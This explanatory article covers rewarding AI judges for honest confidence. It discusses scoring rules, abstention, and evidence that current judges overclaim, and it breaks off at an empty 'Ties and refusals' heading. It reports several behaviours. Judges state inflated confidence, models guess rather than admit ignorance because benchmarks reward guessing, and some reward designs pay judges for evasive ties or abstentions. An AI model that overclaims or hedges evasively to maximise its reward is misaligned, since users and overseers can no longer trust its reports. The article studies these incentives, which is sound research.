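# Rewarding AI judges for honest uncertainty: scoring rules, abstention and the incentives to hedge or overclaim

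## What does an AI judge report, and what would honest uncertainty look like?

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on an output, usually another language model's answer. Developers use judges because paying people to grade every output would cost too much. They can use the verdicts to rank models, to pick the best of several drafts, or as the reward when training another model.

In a pairwise comparison, an AI judge reads a question with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. In grading, it reads a single answer and decides whether the answer is correct or, if there is no answer key, whether it meets each item of a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a rubric, the judge usually marks each criterion true or false, and the answer's reward is the weighted share marked true. In fact-checking, the judge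 decides whether a source supports a claim.

Reply formats vary too. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested judges that name A or B, judges that score each answer, and judges that choose from a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some designs add a label for "unknown". None of these formats includes the judge's confidence, meaning the probability that its verdict is correct, so a near-certain B looks the same as a guessed B.

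### What the confidence is for

If a judge's confidence reports are trustworthy, a user can accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to people. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) builds such a filter for pairwise judges. It shows the judge each pair in both orders, averages the two probabilities, and withholds any verdict whose average is too close to 0.5. A set of human-labelled comparisons determines the threshold. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted verdicts, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The method guarantees the target even for a poor judge, provided the new cases resemble the labelled ones, but it accepts fewer of that judge's verdicts. If more than a tenth of the judge's verdicts are wrong and its probabilities don't separate those from the right ones, the filter accepts almost none.

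A judge's confidence can also determine how strongly its verdict trains another model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses the judge's probability that an answer is correct directly as the reward for the model being trained. The model writes eight answers to a problem, and each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the average of the eight. If the average is 0.5, an answer that the judge puts at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.2. The same answer at 0.99 gets a weight of 0.49, so if it is wrong, training reinforces the error more than twice as strongly.

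With this reward, a small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, matching the result of training on the answer key. On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge's average confidence was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Training on those problems alone still helped, though the score was slightly lower than with the answer key (74.1% against 75.3%, a gap within the noise). Both authors work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, so an outside replication would be useful. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence more cautiously. It scales each training update by confidence, with a floor of one tenth, so a doubtful verdict changes the model less but still has some effect.

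Large developers already train models on AI judges' verdicts. Agnihotri and Kapoor give the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 as examples, and found that none of the developers reported whether the judge's scores were calibrated.

### How a judge learns from rewards

A judge can itself be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and gets a higher reward for some than for others. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges this way at Meta. To create comparisons with a known right verdict, they paired a good answer with a worse one for each of 22,000 prompts. They got the worse answers by answering an altered version of the request or by keeping a wrong solution to a maths problem. The judge assesses each pair several times, each time writing out its reasoning and then a verdict, which gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is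 wrong.

Group-relative training (GRPO is the best-known version) then compares each reward with the group's average. If the judge samples eight verdicts on one pair, five for B and three for A, and B is right, the average reward is 0.625. Each B sample's reward is 0.375 above the average, so training makes replies like it more likely, while each A sample's is 0.625 below, so replies like it become less likely. Some versions, such as the one in *JudgePanel* (2026), also divide these differences by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

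*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this right-or-wrong reward the dominant approach to training judges. The reward doesn't depend on confidence, so when B is the correct answer, a judge that barely favors B earns the same 1 as a judge that is certain of it.

### One comparison, seven replies

A judge might compare A and B and believe with probability 0.7 that B is better. "Believe" is shorthand here for B turning out better in about seven out of ten comparisons with similar evidence. The judge could reply in at least seven ways.

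| Reply | Kind | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|
| "B, probability 0.7" | honest | the whole belief |
| "B, probability 0.99" | overclaim | the right direction, with false certainty |
| "B" | overclaim | the direction only |
| "Probability 0.5" | evasion | a false number |
| "Tie" | evasion | a claim that the answers are equally good |
| "Cannot tell" | evasion | that the judge gives no verdict |
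| text with no readable verdict | evasion | nothing |

The honest reply resembles the format that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used to train judges in *Judging with Confidence*. The judge can reason first, then gives the probability that B is better as a single number in a marked field.

Anyone can check a reported probability of 0.99 against outcomes. A hundred such replies should contain one error, but this judge's would contain about thirty. A bare "B" gives no probability to check, yet a program that only counts verdicts will treat it as certain. In Li and colleagues' formal treatment, a judge that must answer A or B in effect reports a probability of 0 or 1.

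The evasions all omit the judge's lean towards B. Read literally, "tie" also claims that the answers are equally good, and a judge that leans towards B has no particular evidence for that. Ties can also appear in the data when no judge reported one. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of relevance judgments for search results, counted a tie whenever swapping the two texts flipped a judge's preference. That happened in roughly 24% to over 45% of cases, depending on the model. In about three quarters of those ties, the judge's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders, so two contradictory overclaims were counted as a modest-sounding tie.

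A single unreadable reply isn't enough to tell whether the judge made a mistake or avoided giving an answer. Training must still assign that reply a reward, and a high one would encourage judges to garble their replies. Li and colleagues gave unreadable replies the lowest reward available, the same as for a fully confident mistake, and their judges learned to write readable numbers.

### When "cannot tell" is honest

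If the judge's belief in the example were 0.5 instead, "probability 0.5" and "cannot tell" would be accurate, and "B, probability 0.7" would be the overclaim. Whether a report is honest depends on what the judge believes, so nobody can tell an honest abstention from an evasive one just by reading it.

Looking at many cases together can show whether a judge is withholding information when it abstains. One check is to require a verdict in the cases where it abstained. If half of these forced verdicts are right, the judge had nothing to report. If 70% are right, it had information that it withheld by abstaining.

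It also helps to look at where the abstentions fall. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) put questions about court opinions and dissents to language models and offered "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an answer. For most models, this reluctance to commit was the commonest form of disagreement with human annotators, which looks like evasion. But the models were also less certain on the questions where the three human annotators split, which looks like honesty. Both could easily be true at once: some real sense of difficulty, and too high a bar for committing. (These models were annotating legal texts, and the finding carries over to judges of other models' answers only by analogy.)

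When the judge can give a probability, this has an advantage over any abstention because users can decide how much confidence they require. If the judge reports "B, probability 0.7", a strict user can withhold the verdict and a more lenient one can accept it, but neither has that choice if the judge reports only "cannot tell".

### Scoring confidence over many verdicts

A single report of 0.7 is almost impossible to prove wrong, because even if B turns out worse, the judge gave that outcome a 30% chance. The standard measures therefore assess reports in batches.

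A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the verdicts it gives at 70% confidence are correct. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a failure close to the running example. In a test on 490 pairs, A won 46% of the time when the judge put its chances between 0.6 and 0.8 (0.69 on average).

Resolution is how well the reports separate cases with different outcomes. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It is computed by sorting verdicts into bins of similar confidence, often 0.1 wide, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin.

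The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 or 0, and lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it for weather forecasts, partly because some scoring systems encouraged "hedging" or "playing the system".

Suppose three judges give the same ten verdicts, of which seven are correct, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

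| | Discerning judge | Base-rate judge | Overclaiming judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases 1–4 (verdict correct) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cases 5–7 (verdict correct) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cases 8–10 (verdict wrong) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Resolution | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.210 | 0.294 |

The discerning judge is slightly off in both bins, reporting 0.95 where every verdict was correct and 0.55 where half were. The base-rate judge reports its overall accuracy every time. All ten of its verdicts land in one bin and 70% of them are correct, so its ECE is zero, the best of the three judges. But its reports don't help a user tell which verdicts are more likely to be wrong. A user with time to check six verdicts could pick the discerning judge's six low-confidence ones and catch all three errors. With the base-rate judge, the user would have to pick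 six at random and would catch 1.8 errors on average.

The Brier score puts the two in the right order, and a decomposition that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, traces to Murphy in 1973 shows why. The score equals a calibration term, minus resolution, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. The calibration term is the squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over the bins. Resolution is the squared distance of each bin's accuracy from the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. The last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three judges. The discerning judge scores 0.0025 − 0.06 + 0.21, the base-rate judge 0 − 0 + 0.21, and the overclaiming judge 0.0841 − 0 + 0.21. Brier's own illustration was similar: ten forecasts, three of them followed by rain, with 0.19 for the forecaster against 0.42 for someone who says 30%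 every time. (His scale runs to 2, so halve both for the modern version.)

Researchers know the base-rate trick well. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use it in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration alone is an inadequate test. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds that replacing every confidence with the average accuracy doesn't change the verdicts, so publishing only accuracy and calibration error would not reveal the trick. For the same reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but never use it to decide a comparison.

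Resolution is harder to achieve than calibration. As Zhu and Ebert explain in a note on forecast verification, a user can correct calibration afterwards. If verdicts at 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the user can read 0.9 as 0.7. This relabelling doesn't improve resolution. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates the effect of limited resolution in models that answer questions, rather than in judges. In a simulation with well-calibrated confidence and a typical ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

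### Missing knowledge and real disagreement

The 0.7 in the running example could mean two things. One answer may be better, but the judge is unsure which. Or the judge may be certain that qualified raters are split, with seven in ten preferring B and three preferring A, and that further study will not change this. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

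Some of what looks like error by a model reflects disagreement among the humans it is compared with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders of texts. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models' agreement with a held-out human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided the human coders.

Expert labels are more useful where the judge is ignorant than where people disagree, because another label on a contested item only adds one more opinion. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) uses a small statistical model to estimate these two sources of uncertainty separately, and tests it on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Sending experts the 10% of items with the most estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with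 the most total uncertainty. A much cruder rule, sending the items with the fewest labels so far, removed 14.3, so the results support the distinction reasonably well but the model only weakly.

In another of Lail's tests, the judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice from short descriptions, and its stated confidence did not track its accuracy. Its confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the judge was told only that the dice were weighted, though its predictions were about equally wrong in both conditions. This was one judge with one prompt design, but it is hard to see what a user could do with such numbers.

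A confidence report needs a stated meaning as well as a value. Li and colleagues define theirs as the chance that a randomly chosen rater would prefer B, which makes rater disagreement part of the training target. Under that definition, a judge that is certain raters are evenly split is not hedging when it reports 0.5.

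## Why does a right-or-wrong reward push a judge to overclaim or to hedge?

The right-or-wrong reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, whatever confidence the judge states. The judge in the running example assigns probability 0.7 to B being better, so its expected reward for replying "B" is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The expected reward is the same if it replies "B, probability 0.99" or "B, probability 0.51".

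A judge maximizes this reward in expectation by reporting its true belief, but many other reports do equally well. Statisticians call a reward proper if no report has a higher expected value than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class the right-or-wrong score as proper but not strictly proper. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, reach the same result for language models that answer questions and state a confidence.

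### Where the uncertainty goes

The right-or-wrong reward doesn't by itself push the stated number up or down, because a report that is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low earns the same reward as an accurate one. Tan and colleagues still put this reward at the overconfident end of their range because it is the limit of a family of rewards that treat overconfidence more leniently than underconfidence.

Training might move the number by accident, though. Group-relative training reinforces whole replies, including the parts that earned nothing. Suppose the judge tends to write 0.9 when it picks B and 0.6 when it picks A. B is right more often, so training makes the B replies more common, and the 0.9 comes along with them. (This follows from how the training works. It isn't a reported finding, and the drift would go the other way if the judge happened to write lower numbers with its better verdicts.)

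Uncertainty can also show in the spread of repeated verdicts. A judge that believes B is right with probability 0.7 might pick B in seven samples out of ten, and a user could read that split as its confidence. A right-or-wrong reward pushes the split towards certainty. Given that belief, picking B 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while picking B every time has an expected reward of 0.7. *SanSi* (2026) makes the same point about a model that spreads probability over a set of options. It says the reward "trains the answer, not the probability", because the expected reward is highest when one option gets all the probability.

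### Why guessing beats abstaining

If "cannot tell" earns 0, the judge in the example gives up an expected reward of 0.7 by saying it. Even a judge with no idea which answer is better can expect 0.5 from a coin flip, so on average it earns more by overclaiming with a definite verdict than by admitting it cannot tell.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining on any test that marks each answer 1 or 0 and gives every abstention 0. They study models answering questions, but the proof doesn't depend on what the questions are about. It assumes that the number of possible answers is finite and that the test-taker is certain the grader will accept at least one of them, but doesn't know which. At least one answer must then have a probability above zero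 of being accepted, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero. This is true whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept, and a wrong guess never scores less than an abstention, so the paper calls guessing a dominant strategy.

The incentive to guess varies a lot with the chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of this work for general readers, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. A pairwise judge has a much stronger incentive to guess, since it can always expect at least half the full reward by picking a letter.

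Kalai and colleagues also checked how common right-or-wrong marking is in ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, including multiple-choice science exams, competition maths, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software patches work. Nine used it and gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could still score below a partly invented answer.

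The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and the selection favours prominent tests. HELM, one of the benchmark collections the survey drew on, also contains tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer, such as questions that invite a guess based on someone's religion. But the leaderboard HELM features first doesn't include these tests, and developers care most about the scores that people see.

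AI judges can also encourage guessing when they act as graders. The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that at least four of the ten benchmarks use language models to grade answers, and that these graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer that is a confident bluff. If a grader sometimes does this, the expected reward for guessing is higher than the test-taker's chance of being right.

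Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how accuracy can hide the errors that guessing causes. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher, but it made more than three and a half times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

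The difference in accuracy seems to come from willingness to guess rather than knowledge. When both models were told to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

### When hedging pays

A small change to the reward can reverse the incentive. The table gives the expected reward under eight rules for the judge in the running example, whose belief is 0.7. In the linear rule, c is the stated confidence. ECE has no value for a single verdict, so the last row assumes a large batch of cases just like this one.

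| Reward | "B, 0.7" | "B, 0.99" | Tie, 0.5 or "cannot tell" | Best-paid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | B, at any confidence |
| The same, but a tie earns 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 (tie) | B, at any confidence |
| The same, but a tie earns 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 (tie) | tie |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for no verdict | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | B, at any confidence |
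| 1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for no verdict | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | no verdict |
| 0 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for no verdict | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | no verdict |
| Linear: c − 1/2 if right, 1/2 − c if wrong | 0.08 | 0.196 | 0 (at 0.5) | "B, 1.0" |
| Minus the ECE | 0 | −0.29 | −0.20 (at 0.5) | "B, 0.7" |

In a two-way comparison, half credit for a tie never makes a tie the best reply, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. If the credit is higher than that, the judge does best by calling a tie whenever its probability for the likelier answer is below the credit. With a credit of 0.75, it calls a tie even when it is 60% or 70% sure, so its verdict doesn't show which answer it rated likelier.

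A developer could unintentionally give ties a reward of 0.75. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that B is right and can answer A, tie or B, coded as 0, 0.5 and 1. The right verdict is always A or B, and the reward is 1 minus the squared distance from it. A tie always earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while "B" earns 0.7 on average, so the judge picks the tie. With the plain distance instead of its square, the tie earns 0.5 and the judge picks B. The squared reward does favor the most honest answer available, because 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than to 1. The main problem is that the judge can't report 0.7 on a scale with only three points.

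Penalties for errors have a similar effect if replies without a verdict score zero. With a penalty of L, the expected reward for saying "B" is 0.7 − 0.3L, which is below zero once L exceeds about 2.3. If a developer only counts errors and gives no credit for correct verdicts, even a judge that is 99% sure does better on average by giving no verdict. If the rule treats unreadable text as a missing verdict, garbled replies are just as safe, which is why it mattered that Li and colleagues gave them the lowest reward. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty so that it can adjust how often it abstains, but a stated penalty can still be too high for the use at hand.

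The honest report beats the others in the ECE row only because all the cases in the batch are alike. Suppose the judge is 70% sure in half its cases and 90% sure in the other half, and is right exactly that often. Then the base-rate trick works again, because in the long run a report of 0.8 in every case has an ECE of zero, just as honest reports do.

In a finite batch, the judge that always reports 0.8 even gets a lower ECE on average than the honest judge. With 50 cases of each kind, chance alone would give the honest judge an average ECE of about 0.043, compared with about 0.031 for the flat reporter. If the honest judge is right slightly more often than it reported in one bin and slightly less often in the other, both gaps add to its ECE. The flat reporter puts all 100 verdicts in one bin, where these deviations partly cancel out. A developer who rewards low ECE therefore gives the judge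 a small but consistent incentive to discard its resolution.

ECE also doesn't reward correct answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### Why a linear reward makes it worse

If the right-or-wrong reward ignores the judge's stated confidence, letting the judge stake that confidence on its verdict is an obvious remedy that seems fair but fails. Under this rule, a judge that reports confidence c gains c − 1/2 if the verdict is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. A report of 0.5 stakes nothing, and a confident error loses as much as an equally confident success gains.

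Let p be the probability that the verdict is right. The expected reward is

p(c − 1/2) − (1 − p)(c − 1/2) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/2).

The first factor depends only on the judge's belief and the second only on its report. When p is above 1/2, the first factor is positive, so the judge earns more the higher it sets c, up to 1. In the running example, the first factor is 0.4. The honest report earns 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and a report of 1 earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, two and a half times as much. A judge with a belief of 0.51 should also report 1, although that earns it only 0.01.

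A reward that is linear in reported confidence works like a bet at even odds. If you're more likely to win than lose, betting more raises your average winnings, so it's best to bet everything if the average is all you care about. For 0.7 to be the best report, the expected loss from raising confidence must grow faster than the expected gain once the report passes 0.7. Under a linear reward, both grow at constant rates, so this can't happen.

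So the linear reward is worse than the right-or-wrong reward it was meant to fix, because it rewards the judge for stating the highest number, while the right-or-wrong reward is the same whatever number the judge states.

The failure is well known in forecasting theory. With two options, the linear rule's score is the probability the judge gave to the correct option, minus 1/2. Both *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) use it as an example of an improper rule. Gneiting and Raftery reject its counterpart for continuous quantities "despite its intuitive appeal", because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate what they think most likely.

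The same rule can also appear as a penalty on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, with the outcome coded 1 or 0. The judge loses 1 − c if right and c if wrong, which is the linear reward with 1/2 subtracted. Tan and colleagues mention a published training reward of this type, which compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy, and note that it isn't proper either. Smoothing probably helps, because it makes the target closer to a frequency than to a 1 or 0.

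### A mistaken claim about the linear rule

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear rule of this kind as strictly proper. They try to improve the confidence estimates of question-answering models without training them. A model plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions, states its confidence in each answer, and receives a score. The record of the game then goes into the prompt before each new question.

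The main version of the game uses a logarithmic score, which the paper proves is strictly proper. For comparison, Fang and colleagues also built a symmetric version that adds c − 1/k for a correct answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one, where c is the judge's stated confidence and k is the number of options. This version is not strictly proper, although they write that it "keeps strict properness". If the judge's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 1/k). As before, the judge does best by stating the highest confidence allowed when p is above 1/2 and the lowest when p is below 1/2.

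The game has four options and allows confidence from 0.25 to 0.99. Under the linear rule, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should report 0.99, for an expected score of about 0.30, instead of reporting 0.70 and scoring 0.18. A model that is 40% sure should report 0.25, the lowest value allowed, and score 0 instead of the −0.03 it would get by reporting 0.40. The paper's proof for the logarithmic score finds the report at which the slope of the expected score is zero. The linear rule has no such point unless p, the model's true confidence, is exactly 1/2, because the slope is 2p − 1 for every report. The paper mentions that symmetric rules punish confident errors "linearly rather than super-linearly", but treats this as a matter of how strong the feedback is.

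The mistake hardly shows in the results. The logarithmic version did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, but the average difference in ECE was only 0.011, within the variation between runs. This makes sense because the experiment doesn't train the model to maximise its score. The model only reads the record, which also includes a written warning when it is overconfident. Fang and colleagues conclude that other teams can pick whichever proper rule is easier to implement. A team that relied on this conclusion to use the linear rule as a reward in reinforcement learning would reward the model for reporting 0.99.

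### From incentive to behaviour

All of this shows which replies get the most reward, but not that a particular model overclaims because of how it was rewarded. There are decent reasons to be careful about drawing that conclusion.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because leaderboards favour guessing and developers choose data and training methods with those leaderboards in mind. Their survey documents how the leaderboards score answers, but not the later steps, which are plausible. OpenAI says in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The paper also gives a separate reason for confident errors, which applies before any of these rewards. A model that learns to predict text will produce plausible falsehoods about facts that appear only once in its training data, even if the data contain no errors. Right-or-wrong scoring helps explain why later training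 doesn't remove these falsehoods.

The SimpleQA comparison can't settle the question either, because the two models differ in far more than their incentives. If anything, GPT-5-mini shows that the incentive can be resisted, since it declined to answer most of the questions even though it came from the same company, in a field with the same leaderboards.

According to the preprint, models are often well calibrated after learning to predict text and can lose that calibration in later training. The timing fits the incentive explanation, but this evidence is only suggestive because later training changes many things at once.

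The incentive affects judges' behaviour more directly. Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, trained their judges with the right-or-wrong reward itself, so its effect doesn't depend on a leaderboard or a developer's choices. But reinforcement learning can only compare replies that the judge produces. If a judge never writes "cannot tell", training can't teach it that guessing gets a higher reward. A judge that was overconfident before training may also stay that way if the reward doesn't depend on its confidence. To show that the reward caused the overclaiming, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same judge and change only the reward.

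## How do current AI judges behave when they are unsure?

When they are unsure, current AI judges mostly overclaim. Judges that state their confidence usually set it too high on hard comparisons, and fact-checking judges often choose a side even when they could answer that the evidence conflicts. Hedging is more common in at least one setting, where judges compare similar texts one criterion at a time and call them equal more than half the time when allowed to.

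### Confidence on hard and easy comparisons

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges, all since superseded by newer models, on the 350 answer pairs of JudgeBench. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each judge picked an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's confidence was within 15 points of either end of the scale on 72% of the pairs (presumably the top end, since a judge rarely picks an answer it thinks is wrong), but it was right on only 54% of those. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39. The two most accurate judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of the pairs and had an ECE of 0.12.

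The size of these gaps is uncertain, because six of the 14 judges scored below 50% on a two-way choice, which is worse than guessing, and one scored 20%. The paper doesn't explain why. Counting a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders would produce such scores. It would also exaggerate the overconfidence, because a judge's stated confidence applies to a single verdict.

Radharapu and colleagues also used JudgeBench and found smaller gaps in the same direction. For six judges built on Llama and Qwen models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. On RewardBench, an easier test, it was below 0.08 for all six. The improvement probably came from the easier test rather than from judges recognising their own errors better, because a judge that is highly confident in every verdict is better calibrated when more of its verdicts are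 correct.

These six judges also provide a rough check on whether right-or-wrong rewards cause overclaiming. Three are J1 judges, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained with such a reward, and the other three are the same models without that training. On a set of questions with known answers, the ECE of stated confidence rose with training from 0.17 to 0.21 for the small Llama model, fell from 0.13 to 0.07 for the large one, and stayed at about 0.11 for Qwen. So the training didn't reliably make stated confidence worse, which is what one would expect, because the reward ignores the stated number.

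Judges that grade single answers overclaim too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks that included maths, coding and summarising. Always reporting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. Eight small open models averaged 0.414 and four stronger models averaged 0.299, so both groups did worse than this baseline on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, scored 0.232, only slightly better than the baseline.

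### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether fact-checking judges decline to choose a side when they should. The judges read each claim with evidence that human annotators had gathered, then picked one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The main test used 285 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, whose annotators had labelled 150 of them as conflicting.

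One of these claims is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, deciding by majority) answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel chose a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Four newer judges, each working alone, did so on 21% to 48% of them.

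| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims | The same, with a neutral prompt | Chose a side with not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The standard prompt, used for the first and last columns, strongly steered the judges towards "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for this verdict, told the judges not to reduce mixed evidence to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". The neutral prompt only named the four verdicts and briefly explained each. With the neutral prompt, the judges chose a side on about six in ten conflicting claims.

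It isn't clear whether the standard prompt made the judges more discerning or just more likely to answer "conflicting", because the paper contradicts itself. One passage reports fewer false "conflicting" verdicts with the neutral prompt, and another reports fewer with the standard prompt.

The last column covers only 35 claims, so its percentages are rough. But the four judges behaved the same way on a second dataset, which pairs claims with artificially combined sources. They chose a side on 24% to 38% of the claims with conflicting evidence and on 38% to 48% of those without enough evidence. The judges therefore seem reluctant to leave a claim undecided, whether the evidence conflicts or is insufficient.

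The panel was only slightly less confident when it made these errors. Its average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it rightly chose one on a clear claim. The probabilities the model assigned to the words of its verdict were even less useful for detecting errors. In a further run with gpt-oss-120b, the written verdict always had a probability above 0.9999, because the model had already reached a verdict in its preceding reasoning.

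### Did the judges notice the conflict?

Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence again in a fresh conversation and asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On clear claims that they had judged correctly, the two models reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges often failed to recognise conflicts that they had reported earlier, so Xu drew no conclusion about those two.

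So most of these two judges' errors did not come from misunderstanding the evidence. It's less clear that they were aware of the conflict when they gave their verdicts, since a pointed question can draw attention to something a judge would otherwise overlook.

Asking judges to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four, but only partly. With this step, GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 18.0% of conflicting claims instead of 29.3%. That removed 17 overclaims, but the judge also called 11 more one-sided claims "conflicting". For 18 of the 27 conflicting claims where it still chose a side, its own list included evidence against its verdict.

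All these rates depend on the dataset's "conflicting" labels, which nobody has independently validated. Xu planned a review by two people but completed only a trial on 20 claims. One reviewer thought three of the claims should stay labelled "conflicting", and the other chose two different ones. If people disagree this much, some of the judges' apparent overclaims could be reasonable readings of the evidence.

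The exact rates also depend on how the models were run. Xu turned reasoning off or down where possible, so the judges might do better with more reasoning. gpt-oss-120b chose a side on 39% of conflicting claims instead of 48% when a different provider ran it with the same prompt.

### When several judges agree

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems. The vote was unanimous in 14 of the 27 cases where the panel overclaimed and all three votes were available. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to choose a side. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" block the majority cut the panel's overclaiming rate from 18.7% to 10.0%, but also lowered its accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

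*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that newer judges make the same mistakes as each other. It compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two classifiers, Jev and Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five graded the same 5,003 rubric items, which humans had also graded. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

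Some of this overlap may come from the human grades. On most of the tasks with graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human graders followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. Either way, a second judge's agreement adds little assurance when the first is confidently wrong.

In Tian and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges was slightly more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the best single judge. The vote was right on 80% of pairs, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11.

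### Ties and refusals

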